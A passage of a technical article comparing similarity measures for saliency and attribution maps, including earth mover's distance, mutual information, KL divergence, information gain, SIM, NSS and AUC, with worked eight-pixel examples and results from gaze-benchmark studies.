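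A better option is to split each map into evidence for the class and evidence against it, then compare the positive parts with each other and the negative parts with each other. Here both comparisons give a distance of 4 pixels. Splitting the maps keeps the signs, but it produces two scores, and dividing each part by its own total discards the amount of evidence on each side. If one map has no negative scores, its negative part has no mass to compare.

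### Stray saliency and image size

EMD penalises diffuse maps heavily because the mass in faint pixels also has to move. Suppose a share $h$ of a map's mass is spread evenly over the image and the rest matches the reference. The matching part stays in place, so the EMD is $h$ times that of a completely flat map. For G with 10% of its mass spread evenly, the EMD is only 0.175 pixels, but it is much larger in real images.

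If a 224 × 224 map marks a 30 × 30 square in the centre perfectly but has a uniform background at 1% of the square's brightness, its EMD from a clean map of the square is about 27 pixels, the same as if the whole square were 27 pixels out of place. The background would be almost invisible in a heatmap, but it covers so many pixels that it holds 36% of the mass. Stretching the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 would remove this background, but not one that varies from pixel to pixel.

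Comparing the maps' centres of mass helps to distinguish stray saliency from a shifted peak. Rubner and colleagues prove that, for maps with equal totals and ordinary distances, EMD is never smaller than the distance between these centres. The centres of A and B are 1 and 4 pixels from the centre of G, which accounts for their entire scores. The centre of C is also 1 pixel away, so the other 0.75 of its score comes from its spread. This distance takes almost no time to compute, so it is worth reporting alongside EMD.

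Gaps raise EMD less than stray saliency does. If a map lacks a few scattered pixels, the missing mass can be moved a short distance from neighbouring pixels, and Bylinskii and colleagues found EMD the least sensitive of their measures to such gaps.

Empty space that both maps share has no effect on EMD. Adding 792 zeros to the row leaves A's score at 1 and B's at 4, but it changes most of the other measures a great deal. A map flat over all 800 pixels, however, scores 397, far worse than B. So whether a flat map ranks between the near miss and the far miss depends on the size of the image.

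An EMD measured in pixels also depends on resolution. Doubling the width and height of both maps doubles it, even though the maps agree as well as before. For gaze data, degrees of visual angle are a better unit because they don't depend on the file's resolution. Another solution is to divide the EMD by the longest possible distance. In the eight-pixel row that distance is 7, which gives scores of 0.14 for A, 0.25 for C and 0.57 for B. These scores run from 0 to 1, but they change with cropping, and B's score falls to 0.005 in the 800-pixel row.

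In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) use EMD to check attribution maps against known answers and treat 1 as the worst possible result. For maps that sum to 1, that limit holds only if the ground distances are scaled so that the largest is 1. Without such scaling, EMD has no fixed upper limit, as Bylinskii and colleagues note.

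### A map between two targets

EMD can rank a map that misses both targets above a map that hits one. Suppose the reference map T = (0,4,0,0,0,0,4,0) has targets at the second and seventh pixels. The map H = (0,8,0,0,0,0,0,0) puts all its saliency on the first target, and S = (0,0,0,4,4,0,0,0) puts it in the gap between them. Matching H to T means moving half its mass five pixels, for an EMD of 2.5. Matching S to T means moving all its mass two pixels, for an EMD of 2, so S scores better. CC reverses the ranking, with 0.65 for H and −0.33 for S.

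Bylinskii and colleagues found the same preference when they moved a synthetic prediction between two fixated places. They describe EMD as hedging its bets, and none of their other measures showed this preference.

The advantage depends on how the saliency is spread. If S had all its mass on the fourth pixel, it would score 2.5, the same as H. With a Gaussian blur, the left half of a central blob is closer to the left target and the right half is closer to the right one. For two distant targets in one dimension, this gives the central blob an advantage of about 0.8 times the blur's standard deviation, or 28 pixels for the usual standard deviation of 35 pixels.

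With more targets, a map that marks a single point can score better if the point lies between the targets than if it lies on one of them. Suppose three equally important targets form a triangle with sides of 100 pixels. A map that marks one target must move two thirds of its mass 100 pixels, for a score of 67. A map that marks only the centre of the triangle must move all its mass 58 pixels, for a score of 58.

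Whether this is a fault depends on the use. If a program crops a photograph around the predicted point, a crop centred between two faces may include both, while a crop centred on one face may lose the other. Here an error does more harm the farther it is from the target, so EMD gives the more useful map the better score. But a radiologist looking for two nodules would learn more from a map that marks one of them than from one that highlights the healthy tissue in between. Hedging may also be one reason EMD agrees poorly with people who compare maps by eye.

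Capping the ground distance can remove the preference for the middle. With a cap of 2 pixels, H scores 1, because half its mass is already in place and each unit of the rest counts as moving 2 pixels, while S still scores 2. Any cap below 4 pixels gives H a better score than S here. When EMD is used to check whether a map finds separate objects, the cap should therefore be well below the usual distance between them.

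## Mutual information: does one map predict the other?

Mutual information (MI) measures how much we learn about a pixel's value in one map from its value in the other. Unlike earth mover's distance, it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, or on whether the two maps agree or are opposites.

### Entropy and the joint histogram

MI is built from entropy, which measures uncertainty. If $p(m)$ is the share of pixels in map M that have the value $m$, the entropy in bits is

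$$H(M)=-\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m).$$

*Mutual information based registration of medical images* (Pluim, Maintz and Viergever, 2003) illustrates entropy with a one-year-old who uses four words about equally often, which gives an entropy of 1.96 bits. Later the child knows eight words but says "no" 80% of the time, and the entropy falls to 1.25 bits because the next word is easier to guess. Most saliency maps also have low entropy, because nearly every pixel is close to zero and therefore easy to guess. In the eight-pixel example, G has two 4s and six 0s, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The flat map C has an entropy of 0.

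To compare two maps, we count how often each pair of values occurs at the same pixel. This count is the joint histogram. For A and G, one pixel is bright in both maps, one is bright only in A, one is bright only in G, and five are dark in both. Dividing by eight gives the joint probabilities $p(m,g)$, and the entropy formula applied to them gives the joint entropy $H(M,G)$. Then

$$I(M,G)=H(M)+H(G)-H(M,G)=\sum_{m,g}p(m,g)\log_2\frac{p(m,g)}{p(m)\,p(g)}.$$

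The second form compares the observed pairs with those we would expect if the maps were unrelated. MI is symmetric, never negative, and 0 only if the values are independent. It can't exceed the entropy of either map. For A and G the joint entropy is 1.55 bits, so MI is 0.07 bits.

Because the upper limit varies from map to map, researchers often normalise MI. Pluim and colleagues describe two versions:

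$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{H(M)+H(G)}{H(M,G)},\qquad \mathrm{ECC}=\frac{2\,I(M,G)}{H(M)+H(G)}.$$

Normalised mutual information (NMI) ranges from 1 to 2, and the entropy correlation coefficient (ECC) ranges from 0 to 1. Ranking maps by either measure gives the same order, because ECC = 2 − 2/NMI.

### Why medical imaging adopted it

MI became popular in medicine as a way to align scans from different machines, a task called registration. A tissue that is bright in one scan may be dark in the other. In *Three-Dimensional Assessment of Temporomandibular Joint Using MRI-CBCT Image Registration*, for example, tooth enamel is the brightest material in the X-ray scan but gives a very low signal in the MRI scan. MI requires only a consistent relation between the two brightness scales, not the linear one that the correlation coefficient (CC) assumes.

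Maes, Collignon and colleagues (1997), in *Multimodality Image Registration by Maximization of Mutual Information*, and Viola and Wells (1997), in *Alignment by Maximization of Mutual Information*, independently developed the idea of aligning images by maximizing their mutual information. When two scans line up, each tissue produces a tight cluster in the joint histogram, and misalignment scatters the clusters. Pluim and colleagues compared an MRI scan with a rotated copy of itself. The joint entropy, which rises as the clusters scatter, was 3.82 with no rotation, 6.79 after two degrees and 7.15 after ten.

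Joint entropy alone is a poor guide, because it is also low when the scans overlap only in empty background. MI avoids much of this problem by including the entropy of each scan, which is low there too. For the same reason, two blank saliency maps have an MI of 0, whereas structural similarity (SSIM) gives them a perfect score.

But registration is a less demanding use of a measure, because the program tries many alignments of the same two scans and the score only has to peak at the right one. People who compare saliency maps usually keep the alignment fixed and interpret the score itself, often across many images. They also know in advance that high values should match high values, so they have less need for a measure that gives a high score to any consistent relation.

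### A far miss can beat a near miss

With two levels per map, dark and bright, the example gives these scores:

| Score against G | A (near miss) | B (far miss) | C (flat) | Inverted copy of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI in bits | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.81 |
| NMI (1 to 2) | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1 | 2 |
| ECC (0 to 1) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| CC | 0.33 | −0.33 | undefined | −1 |

B scores higher than A because its bright pixels are more informative. G is always dark where B is bright, but is equally likely to be bright or dark where A is bright. The inverted copy, (4,4,0,0,4,4,4,4), marks everything except the right pixels, yet gets the highest possible score because we could reconstruct G from it perfectly. *Image Registration for Visualizing Magnetic Flux Leakage Testing under Different Orientations* states the general rule that dependence is greatest when the values map one-to-one. Normalising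 doesn't help, since it only changes the scale.

MI depends only on proportions, so a large heatmap with a quarter of its pixels bright and the same share of overlap would give the same numbers as this short row. The far miss would still score higher. In a sparse map, though, the order reverses. If we add 792 zeros to the row, the ECC is 0.35 for A and less than 0.001 for B. Two small unrelated peaks would rarely overlap anyway, so the lack of overlap provides almost no information. MI is therefore most likely to give a miss a high score when the maps are broad and smooth.

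MI ignores the direction of a relationship, which is sometimes useful. The map (0,0,4,4,0,0,4,4) marks the same pixels as the signed reference (0,0,4,4,0,0,−4,−4), but their CC is 0. Their MI is 1 bit, the most that a map with two equally common values can share. MI can also be computed on negative scores without preparation, but it can't detect when a method swaps evidence for a class with evidence against it. Reporting CC as well would reveal a complete reversal.

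### Bins, sparse maps and small samples

The scores in a real map can take thousands of values, so we have to group them into bins, and MI can depend heavily on how we group them. Suppose we set the first pixel of both G and B to 40. With eight equal bins from 0 to 40, the values 0 and 4 fall into the same bin. The binned maps are then identical and have an ECC of 1, although their other bright pixels don't overlap. With separate bins for 0, 4 and 40, the ECC is 0.53.

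Too many bins cause the opposite problem. If every pixel in a map has a different value and falls in its own bin, each value in one map occurs with exactly one value in the other. Any two such maps therefore have the maximum mutual information, which is 3 bits for eight pixels.

Even with moderate numbers of bins, chance patterns push the estimate up. For two unrelated maps with $K$ evenly filled bins each and $n$ independent pixels, the expected MI is roughly

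$$\frac{(K-1)^2}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

provided that there are many more pixels than cells in the joint histogram. For 224 × 224 noise maps with 8 bins, this is only 0.0007 bits. With 256 bins there are more cells than pixels, and a direct calculation gives about 1 bit for maps that have nothing in common. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth attribution map are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller and the bias larger than the pixel count implies. Enlarging a 14 × 14 map to 224 × 224 adds pixels but no new evidence.

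In the eight-pixel row, which is an extreme case, two bright pixels placed at random have an average MI with G of 0.13 bits, more than either A or B scores. Adjusted mutual information, which statisticians use to compare groupings of data, subtracts this average and rescales the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. A then scores −0.08 and B −0.01, so B still scores higher, but neither does better than chance.

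The low entropy of sparse maps also limits their score. In the 800-pixel row, even a perfect copy of G has an MI of only 0.025 bits, down from 0.81. Averaging raw MI over images would therefore give more weight to images whose reference has a large salient area. ECC corrects for this limit but not for the bias from chance.

Pluim and colleagues describe Parzen windowing, a smoother alternative to counting that spreads each pixel's contribution over nearby bins, usually with a Gaussian. This reduces the effect of bin edges but still requires choosing the Gaussian's width. A paper that reports MI should state the number of bins, the range they cover and any smoothing.

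### The joint histogram contains no positions

Like CC, MI depends only on the pairs of values, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way leaves it unchanged. The two-pixel miss, (0,0,0,0,4,4,0,0), therefore gets the same MI as B.

Pluim and colleagues list several attempts to include spatial information in registration. Some researchers combined MI with a score for how well the edges in the two scans line up. Others counted pairs of values a fixed distance apart within each image. These changes could be useful for saliency maps, but the evidence for them comes from aligning scans.

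One could also compute MI in small windows, as is done for SSIM. Maintz, Meijering and Viergever warn in *General Multimodal Elastic Registration Based on Mutual Information* that local histograms often have too little statistical power for this. In an 11 × 11 window with 8 bins, two unrelated noise maps would have an average MI of about a third of a bit. Each window would also need its own score, and a window that is empty in either map would score 0.

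### Kullback–Leibler divergence and information gain

Two other measures from information theory are common in gaze research and easy to confuse with MI. Both treat a saliency map as a probability distribution over places, so a pixel's value is the probability that someone looks there. MI instead treats the two maps' pixels as a sample of paired values and measures how well one value predicts the other.

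Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures the information lost when a map M stands in for the reference G. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the values of M and G at pixel $i$, after dividing each map by its total, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,M)=\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The KL divergence between two saliency maps is 0 for a perfect match, and lower is better. Mutual information (MI) is also a KL divergence, but it compares the joint distribution of the maps' pixel values with the joint distribution they would have if the maps were independent.

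If M is zero where G is not, KL is infinite. Bylinskii and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, inside the formula. The size of the constant then determines how severe the penalty is.

Information gain (IG) uses the recorded gaze points directly. It measures how much better a map predicts them than a baseline map does, usually one that reflects people's general tendency to look at the centre. With $N$ gaze points at pixels $i_1,\dots,i_N$ and baseline values $b_i$,

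$$\mathrm{IG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\log_2 p_{i_k}-\log_2 b_{i_k}\right).$$

The result is in bits per fixation, and a score above 0 means the map predicts fixations better than the baseline does. Bylinskii and colleagues add the same kind of constant here. In other fields, "information gain" can also mean MI.

In the example, one person looked at each of G's two bright pixels, and the flat map is the baseline. The table also includes the wide map W = (0,0,4,4,4,4,0,0). The KL and IG scores use the tiny constant.

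| Score against G | A (near miss) | B (far miss) | C (flat) | W (too wide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI in bits (higher is better) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.31 |
| KL in bits (lower is better) | 25.5 | 51 | 2 | 1 |
| IG in bits per fixation (higher is better) | −23.5 | −49 | 0 | 1 |

KL and IG score the near miss better than the far miss, but they score the flat map much better than both. A assigns almost no probability to a place where someone looked, and the logarithm penalizes that error heavily, so these measures can rate a sparse gaze prediction below a uniform map.

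KL is also asymmetric. Approximating G with W loses only 1 bit, but approximating W with G would lose infinitely many without the constant. KL compares the maps location by location but ignores the distances between locations, so the two-pixel miss gets the same score as B, and shuffling both maps in the same way doesn't change the score.

These measures suit models that predict probabilities. Dividing an attribution map by its total makes it add up to 1, but doesn't make its values probabilities of where people will look. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) nevertheless lists KL and IG among the gaze measures it adapts to compare attribution maps. It compares the maps of ordinary image classifiers with those of ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images by matching their parts to learned prototypes. This comparison has no gaze points, so using IG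 requires someone to decide which pixels count as fixated and what the baseline should be.

### How explanation studies have used MI

Explanation researchers have mostly used MI for purposes other than comparing two maps. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, Nguyen and Martínez (2020) measure MI between an explanation and the model's output, where a high score is good, and between an explanation and the input, where a low score means a simpler explanation. *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a single-image version of MI to produce a saliency map.

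Dembinsky and colleagues cite only one paper for MI as a similarity measure between saliency maps, *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* (2023). In it, Sun, Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays from people with COVID-19, other lung conditions or healthy lungs. They then added a small patch to 10% of the training images, changed the labels of those images and retrained the classifier so that the patch triggered a chosen diagnosis, which it did more than 95% of the time. Because they knew where each patch was, they could check whether seven explanation methods found it.

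For that check they used the overlap between the highlighted region and the patch. They used MI, normalised cross-correlation and SSIM only to compare the methods' maps with one another, and treated high average agreement as desirable. Occlusion and ablation, which hide or remove parts of the input, agreed well with the other methods on all three measures. By MI, GradCAM also agreed well with the others, while guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM agreed relatively little.

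Their own overlap results, which show how well each method found the known cause, are a reason not to treat agreement as a sign of quality. In the tests with patches computed from the model's gradients and placed at random, guided backpropagation had the best overlap at all three patch sizes, between 0.66 and 0.70 out of 1, despite its low agreement with other methods. GradCAM, which had high agreement, had the worst overlap, between 0.03 and 0.18. Dembinsky and colleagues pass on a related warning that checking one explanation method against another may reproduce biases they share.

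The MI scores are hard to interpret because the paper's main text doesn't give the number of bins. Computing MI took about 250 seconds for a 128 × 128 image, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for the other measures. A joint histogram needs only one pass through the pixels, so the delay probably came from the software. A program that loops over every pair of distinct values, up to 268 million pairs, could be that slow. If each distinct value had its own bin, the scores would partly reflect how many different values each method produces.

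This is weak support for using MI to compare saliency maps. Sun and colleagues showed that MI can be computed and is high between maps from methods that work similarly, but they did not test whether a higher MI means a better explanation. They could have used their patches to test this by computing MI between each attribution map and a mask of the patch, then checking whether MI ranked the methods in the same order as overlap did.

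## What experiments with human gaze show about each measure

We can use gaze data to test the measures themselves, because we know in advance that some maps should score better than others. For example, one person's gaze should predict other people's gaze better than a flat map does. Bylinskii and colleagues used comparisons like this to test eight measures: CC, EMD, KL, information gain (IG), histogram intersection (SIM), normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) and two versions of AUC. Neither their study nor the two other comparisons of measures described below tested structural similarity or mutual information, so these experiments provide no evidence about either.

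### SIM, NSS and AUC

SIM divides each map by its total and adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the values after division, then

$$\mathrm{SIM}=\sum_i \min(p_i,q_i)=1-\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i| .$$

Identical maps score 1 and maps that don't overlap score 0. The second form rescales the sum of absolute differences, so SIM does not account for spatial distance. Swapping the two maps doesn't change the score. Bylinskii and colleagues describe SIM as penalizing misses more than false alarms, and as with CC, this difference comes from proportions. Removing one of G's two bright pixels lowers SIM to 0.5, while adding a third lowers it only to 0.67.

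NSS uses the recorded gaze points without blurring them. It rescales the map M to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the $N$ gaze points $i_1,\dots,i_N$:

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{M_{i_k}-\bar M}{s_M}.$$

An NSS of 1 means that people looked at places whose saliency was, on average, one standard deviation above the map's mean. Its close relation to CC is exact if we leave out the blur. Let F be a map that counts the gaze points at each pixel. Then

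$$\mathrm{NSS}=\mathrm{CC}(M,F)\times\frac{s_F}{\bar F}.$$

The last factor depends only on the gaze data, so on any one image the two scores rank maps in the same order, except for differences caused by blurring the reference. The factor grows as gaze becomes more concentrated, so NSS scores from different datasets are not comparable. For example, with one gaze point on each of G's bright pixels, a perfect map has an NSS of 1.73 in the eight-pixel row and about 20 after we add 792 zeros.

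AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen fixated pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen other pixel, with ties counted as half. Chance performance is 0.5. The curve plots the share of fixations above a threshold against the share of other pixels above it as the threshold is lowered, and the area under the curve equals this probability.

AUC depends only on the order of the values. The map (0,0,4,4,3,3,0,0) has a perfect AUC of 1, although 43% of its saliency is in the wrong place. Its CC is 0.73.

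People tend to look at the centre of any photograph, so a blob in the centre gets a good AUC without using the image. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by comparing the pixels people looked at in an image with places where people looked in other images. In the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *results COCO Freeview*, a table of scores on everyday photographs, a map of people's centre bias has an AUC of 0.80 and a shuffled AUC of 0.50.

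The table assumes one gaze point on each of G's bright pixels. For shuffled AUC, it also assumes that people looked at the two central pixels in other images. W is the wide map (0,0,4,4,4,4,0,0).

| Score against G | A (near miss) | B (far miss) | C (flat) | W (too wide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| NSS | 0.58 | −0.58 | undefined | 1 |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
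| Shuffled AUC | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A does worst on shuffled AUC because its peak is exactly in the centre of the row, where people look anyway. On the other three measures, the map that misses by two pixels scores the same as B.

Implementations of AUC vary, and papers name them inconsistently. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, which scores gaze models on private data, counts every pixel as an "other" pixel, including the fixated ones. Under that rule, G scores only 0.875 against its own gaze points. "AUC-Borji" means shuffled AUC in some papers and ordinary AUC with randomly sampled pixels in others.

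### Five maps of known quality

Bylinskii and colleagues scored four simple predictions on their 300 photographs: the gaze of a single observer, a blob in the centre, the fixation map of a different image, and a flat map. To estimate the best score that an unlimited number of observers could achieve, they predicted one group's gaze from that of another group of the same size, for groups of 1 to 19 people, and extrapolated the curve.

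| Map | CC | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC | SIM | EMD (lower is better) | KL (lower is better) | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited observers | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Single observer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 3.48 | 6.19 | −8.49 |
| Centre blob | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 3.72 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Another image's gaze | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 4.59 | 6.12 | −6.90 |
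| Flat map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 6.35 | 2.09 | −1.24 |

CC, NSS, both kinds of AUC and EMD score the single observer above the centre blob. SIM, KL and IG score the centre blob higher, and KL and IG also score the flat map above the single observer. A person looks at only four to six places in two seconds, so that person's map is close to zero over most of the image, including many places where other people looked. KL and IG heavily penalise those near-zero values, which the flat map doesn't have.

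The penalty can be appropriate if a map is meant as a probability. A value of zero then means that nobody will ever look there, which makes one observer's map badly wrong. The penalty makes little sense for a map that only marks important places.

KL and IG contain almost the same information, because IG is approximately the KL of the baseline minus the KL of the map, converted to bits. For the flat map, this formula gives (1.24 − 2.09)/ln 2 = −1.23, and the measured IG is −1.24. The match is looser for the single observer, where the formula gives −7.1 and the measured IG is −8.49, partly because KL uses the blurred fixation map and IG uses the raw gaze points.

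Centre bias raises a map's score more under EMD than under CC. On a scale where the flat map scores 0% and a perfect map 100%, the centre blob scores 41% under EMD and 38% under CC, while the single observer scores 45% and 53%. The blob is never very far from where people look, because they mostly look near the centre. The raw EMD scores are presumably in cells of the researchers' shrunken grid. If each cell is 32 pixels wide, the flat map's saliency is on average about 200 pixels out of place and the single observer's about 110.

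A SIM of 0.4 is a very poor score, even though it may look decent beside a CC of 0.4. The flat map already scores 0.33, and gaze from another image scores only 0.34.

### What happens when salient pixels go missing

In another experiment, Bylinskii and colleagues set a random selection of the above-average pixels in the fixation maps to zero and scored the damaged maps against the originals. They expressed each loss as a percentage of the usable range, from the human limit to the score of a flat map. A loss of more than 100% means the damaged map scored worse than a flat one.

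| Salient pixels removed | EMD | CC | NSS | AUC | SIM | IG | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 15% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 114% | 122% |
| 50% | 3% | 30% | 34% | 36% | 61% | 237% | 270% |
| 75% | 17% | 50% | 52% | 60% | 82% | 352% | 391% |

The CC scores follow from the formula. If a map is mostly empty and we keep a random fraction $k$ of its salient pixels, both the covariance and the variance of the damaged map shrink by a factor of about $k$. CC divides the covariance by the square root of this variance, so it is roughly $\sqrt{k}$. This predicts scores of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.50, and the measured scores were 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50. NSS loses about the same share because it is closely related to CC.

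With 75% of the salient pixels removed, SIM fell by 0.55 and CC by 0.50. SIM looks much more sensitive than CC mostly because these losses are expressed as percentages of each measure's usable range. A flat map scores 0.33 on SIM, which leaves a usable range of 0.67, so a fall of 0.55 becomes an 82% loss.

KL is different because its 391% depends partly on the tiny constant chosen in the software, since every deleted pixel is a zero where the reference is positive.

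The EMD result is also less general than it looks. The researchers shrank the maps before computing EMD, so if each cell averages a block of 32 × 32 pixels, it combines about a thousand of them. Randomly deleting half the pixels in a bright cell roughly halves its saliency, and dividing the map by its total then restores most of the loss. Shrinking and rescaling the map therefore removed most of the deletion's effect before EMD was computed. The larger loss at 75% deletion probably comes from the faint pixels, which the researchers did not delete and which by then held a much larger share of the total. Deleting whole regions would be a harder test for EMD, since the missing saliency would have to come from far away.

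### Do the measures rank models alike?

There is little reason to report two measures that always rank models in the same order. Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the gaze models on the MIT benchmark by each measure and computed the rank correlation between each pair of rankings. Among NSS, CC, AUC, EMD and SIM, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. Roughly one pair of models in five changes order at a correlation of 0.76, and one in sixteen at 0.98. KL and IG produced rankings similar to each other but different from the rest. Shuffled AUC's ranking also differed, because it penalises models that include a centre bias.

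The paper treats SIM somewhat inconsistently, placing it in the group of measures that agree but also listing it with KL and IG as a measure that ranks models differently.

EMD belongs to the group even though it is the only one of these measures that depends on distance. Bylinskii and colleagues suggest that this is because EMD rewards centre bias, as the others do, and because the models of the time mostly made complete misses, such as overlooking a face, rather than near misses. They add that this could change as models improve. Since the high correlation comes from a particular set of models, it would be risky to conclude that EMD is redundant for attribution maps, which may miss in other ways.

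*Saliency and Human Fixations* (Riche, Duvinage and colleagues, 2013) compared how 12 measures rank 12 models on 235 images. Agreement between rankings was measured with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Five measures together reached a W of 0.98. These were NSS, CC, SIM, AUC and a percentile score, which is the share of pixels less salient than the fixated one. Based on the published rankings, the rank correlation with this group is about 0.87 for EMD, 0.73 for shuffled AUC and 0.53 for KL.

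The two studies find the same pattern but draw different conclusions. Riche and colleagues recommend reporting one measure from the group together with shuffled AUC and KL, because those two add information. They say KL ranks models differently because it compares only the maps' statistical distributions and ignores space, but their formula compares the maps pixel by pixel, as CC and SIM do. KL's extreme response to near-zero predictions is a better explanation. If so, the information KL adds is mostly about whether a model's developers happened to avoid zeros.

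Emami (2013), in *An Improved Saliency Mechanism for Computer Vision*, tested which measure best separates human gaze from random points. Emami and Hoberock published a version of the test the same year. Each of the 1,003 images had 75 fixations from 15 people. Emami built a reference map from 40 to 70 of these fixations, a human map from the rest, and a random map from the same number of points scattered over the image. A good measure should give the human map a high score and the random map a low one. For each measure, Emami chose the score threshold that made the fewest errors in telling the two apart, over 702,100 maps of each kind.

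| Measure | Errors, original maps | Errors after histogram matching |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 1.56% | 1.39% |
| Cosine similarity | 1.89% | 1.50% |
| Saliency at fixations, relative to the map's average | 3.90% | 0.63% |
| AUC | 4.16% | 1.96% |
| KL | 21.45% | 43.56% |

Histogram matching changes a map's values to match the reference's distribution while keeping their order. Emami considered this necessary for a fair comparison and so preferred the score in the third row, a close relative of NSS. The MIT benchmark also used histogram matching until September 2014, then dropped it because it inflated some models' scores and deflated others'.

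KL's poor result does not apply to the KL used in gaze benchmarks, because Emami computed it between the distributions of the maps' values, ignoring which pixel had which value. Histogram matching makes those distributions nearly identical, so we should expect an error rate close to the 50% of guessing.

The test is also rather easy, because random points spread over the whole image while human gaze gathers near the centre, so a measure can pass by detecting centre bias. Emami's threshold for CC corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. The centre blob scored 0.38 in the later study by Bylinskii and colleagues, so it would count as human by this standard, though the comparison is rough because the images differ. Separating one image's gaze from another's would have been a more useful test than separating gaze from random points.

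### What Bylinskii and colleagues recommend

Bylinskii and colleagues recommend CC or NSS for a benchmark that accepts any kind of saliency map and in which models should predict centre bias. They say that one of the two is enough. Both measures make few assumptions about the input. For models that predict probabilities, they recommend KL and IG. For detection tasks, they recommend KL, IG and AUC, because missed targets should be penalized heavily. For cropping or compressing images, where it matters how much more salient one region is than another, they suggest NSS or SIM.

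They left EMD out of their main recommendation because it is slow and hard to use as a training target, not because it performed badly. They say it could be useful where a prediction may be slightly out of place. Its slowness matters less when comparing only a few hundred attribution maps at low resolution.

These recommendations come mostly from reasoning about what raises the score in each formula. The experiments confirm that the measures behave as expected from their formulas, but they can't show which behaviour is desirable.

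### A separate map for each measure

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2018), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, argue that much of the disagreement between measures comes from scoring the same map under several of them. They define a model as a probability density, which gives the chance that the next fixation falls on each pixel. From this density they derive the map with the best expected score under each measure.

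| Measure | Map with the best expected score |
|---|---|
| NSS, IG | The density itself |
| AUC | Any map that puts the pixels in the same order as the density |
| Shuffled AUC | The density divided by the general centre bias |
| KL, CC | The density, blurred as much as the fixation map (an approximation for CC) |
| SIM | A slightly sparser version of the blurred density, found numerically |

Let $e_i$ be the value of the fixation map at pixel $i$, which varies with the people we record, and let $m_i$ be the value of our map there. Our map affects the expected KL only through the term $-\sum_i \mathbb{E}[e_i]\log m_i$, which is smallest when $m_i=\mathbb{E}[e_i]$. The expected fixation map is the blurred density, so the blurred density is the best map to submit for KL.

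SIM differs from the other measures because it depends on absolute differences, which favour a median over a mean. Suppose people look at one pixel with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and we score a map against a single unblurred fixation. A map of the true probabilities has an expected SIM of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A map that puts everything on the more likely pixel has an expected SIM of 0.6, so leaving out a place where people look 40% of the time raises the expected score. The effect shrinks as the number of fixations grows.

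Kümmerer and colleagues checked their results with fixations drawn from an invented density, so they knew the right answer exactly. Two maps derived from the same, perfectly correct model received different scores. The map designed for AUC, which spreads its values evenly from lowest to highest, had a CC of 0.68 and a SIM of 0.54, while the map designed for CC had a CC of 0.94 and a SIM of 0.82.

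They then tested six real models on 1,003 photographs. When they scored the plain density on every measure, the older model SalGAN beat DeepGaze II on SIM, KL and CC (0.749 to 0.733 on CC), but lost on AUC, NSS and IG. Blurring the densities for CC raised DeepGaze II's score to 0.807 and SalGAN's to only 0.765. With the right map for each measure, DeepGaze II came first on all seven. The paper says that all the rankings then agree, which is true except on SIM, where two of the weaker models swap places but differ by only 0.0004.

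This is strong evidence that many of the reversals in gaze benchmarks come from the form of the maps rather than from how well the models predict gaze, but it leaves some questions open.

DeepGaze II was the only one of the six models that already produced probabilities. Kümmerer and colleagues converted the other five by using the gaze data to fit a centre bias and a curve that maps saliency to probability. This evened out differences in scale and centre bias, which Bylinskii and colleagues had identified as major causes of disagreement between measures. Six models of clearly different quality are also easier to rank consistently than a dozen of similar quality.

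The method also can't guarantee that the measures will agree when models are wrong. Suppose a model of the eight-pixel row gives the fourth and fifth pixels a probability of 49% each and divides the remaining 2% among the other six. This is A, the near miss, with a small minimum probability at every pixel. The density is already the right map for NSS and IG, and it puts the pixels in the right order for AUC. Its NSS is 0.58 and its AUC 0.67, both better than a flat model's, but its IG is 1.6 bits per fixation worse than the flat model's. NSS and AUC give the model credit for being partly right, while IG penalises it for being so confident about the part it got wrong. The measures score different things, and no choice of map removes that difference.

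The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark has no saliency map specific to earth mover's distance (EMD), because nobody has an analytic solution for the map with the lowest expected EMD.

The benchmark now uses this method for models submitted as probabilities. According to *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, by Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues, it scores ordinary saliency maps as submitted, so these can still produce conflicting results. On the December 2025 version of the benchmark's *Leaderboard MIT300*, a commercial model called Clueify ranked third by AUC (0.881) but 23rd by CC (0.575). A map that orders the pixels well but spaces their values badly would produce this pattern.

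### Does this help with attribution maps?

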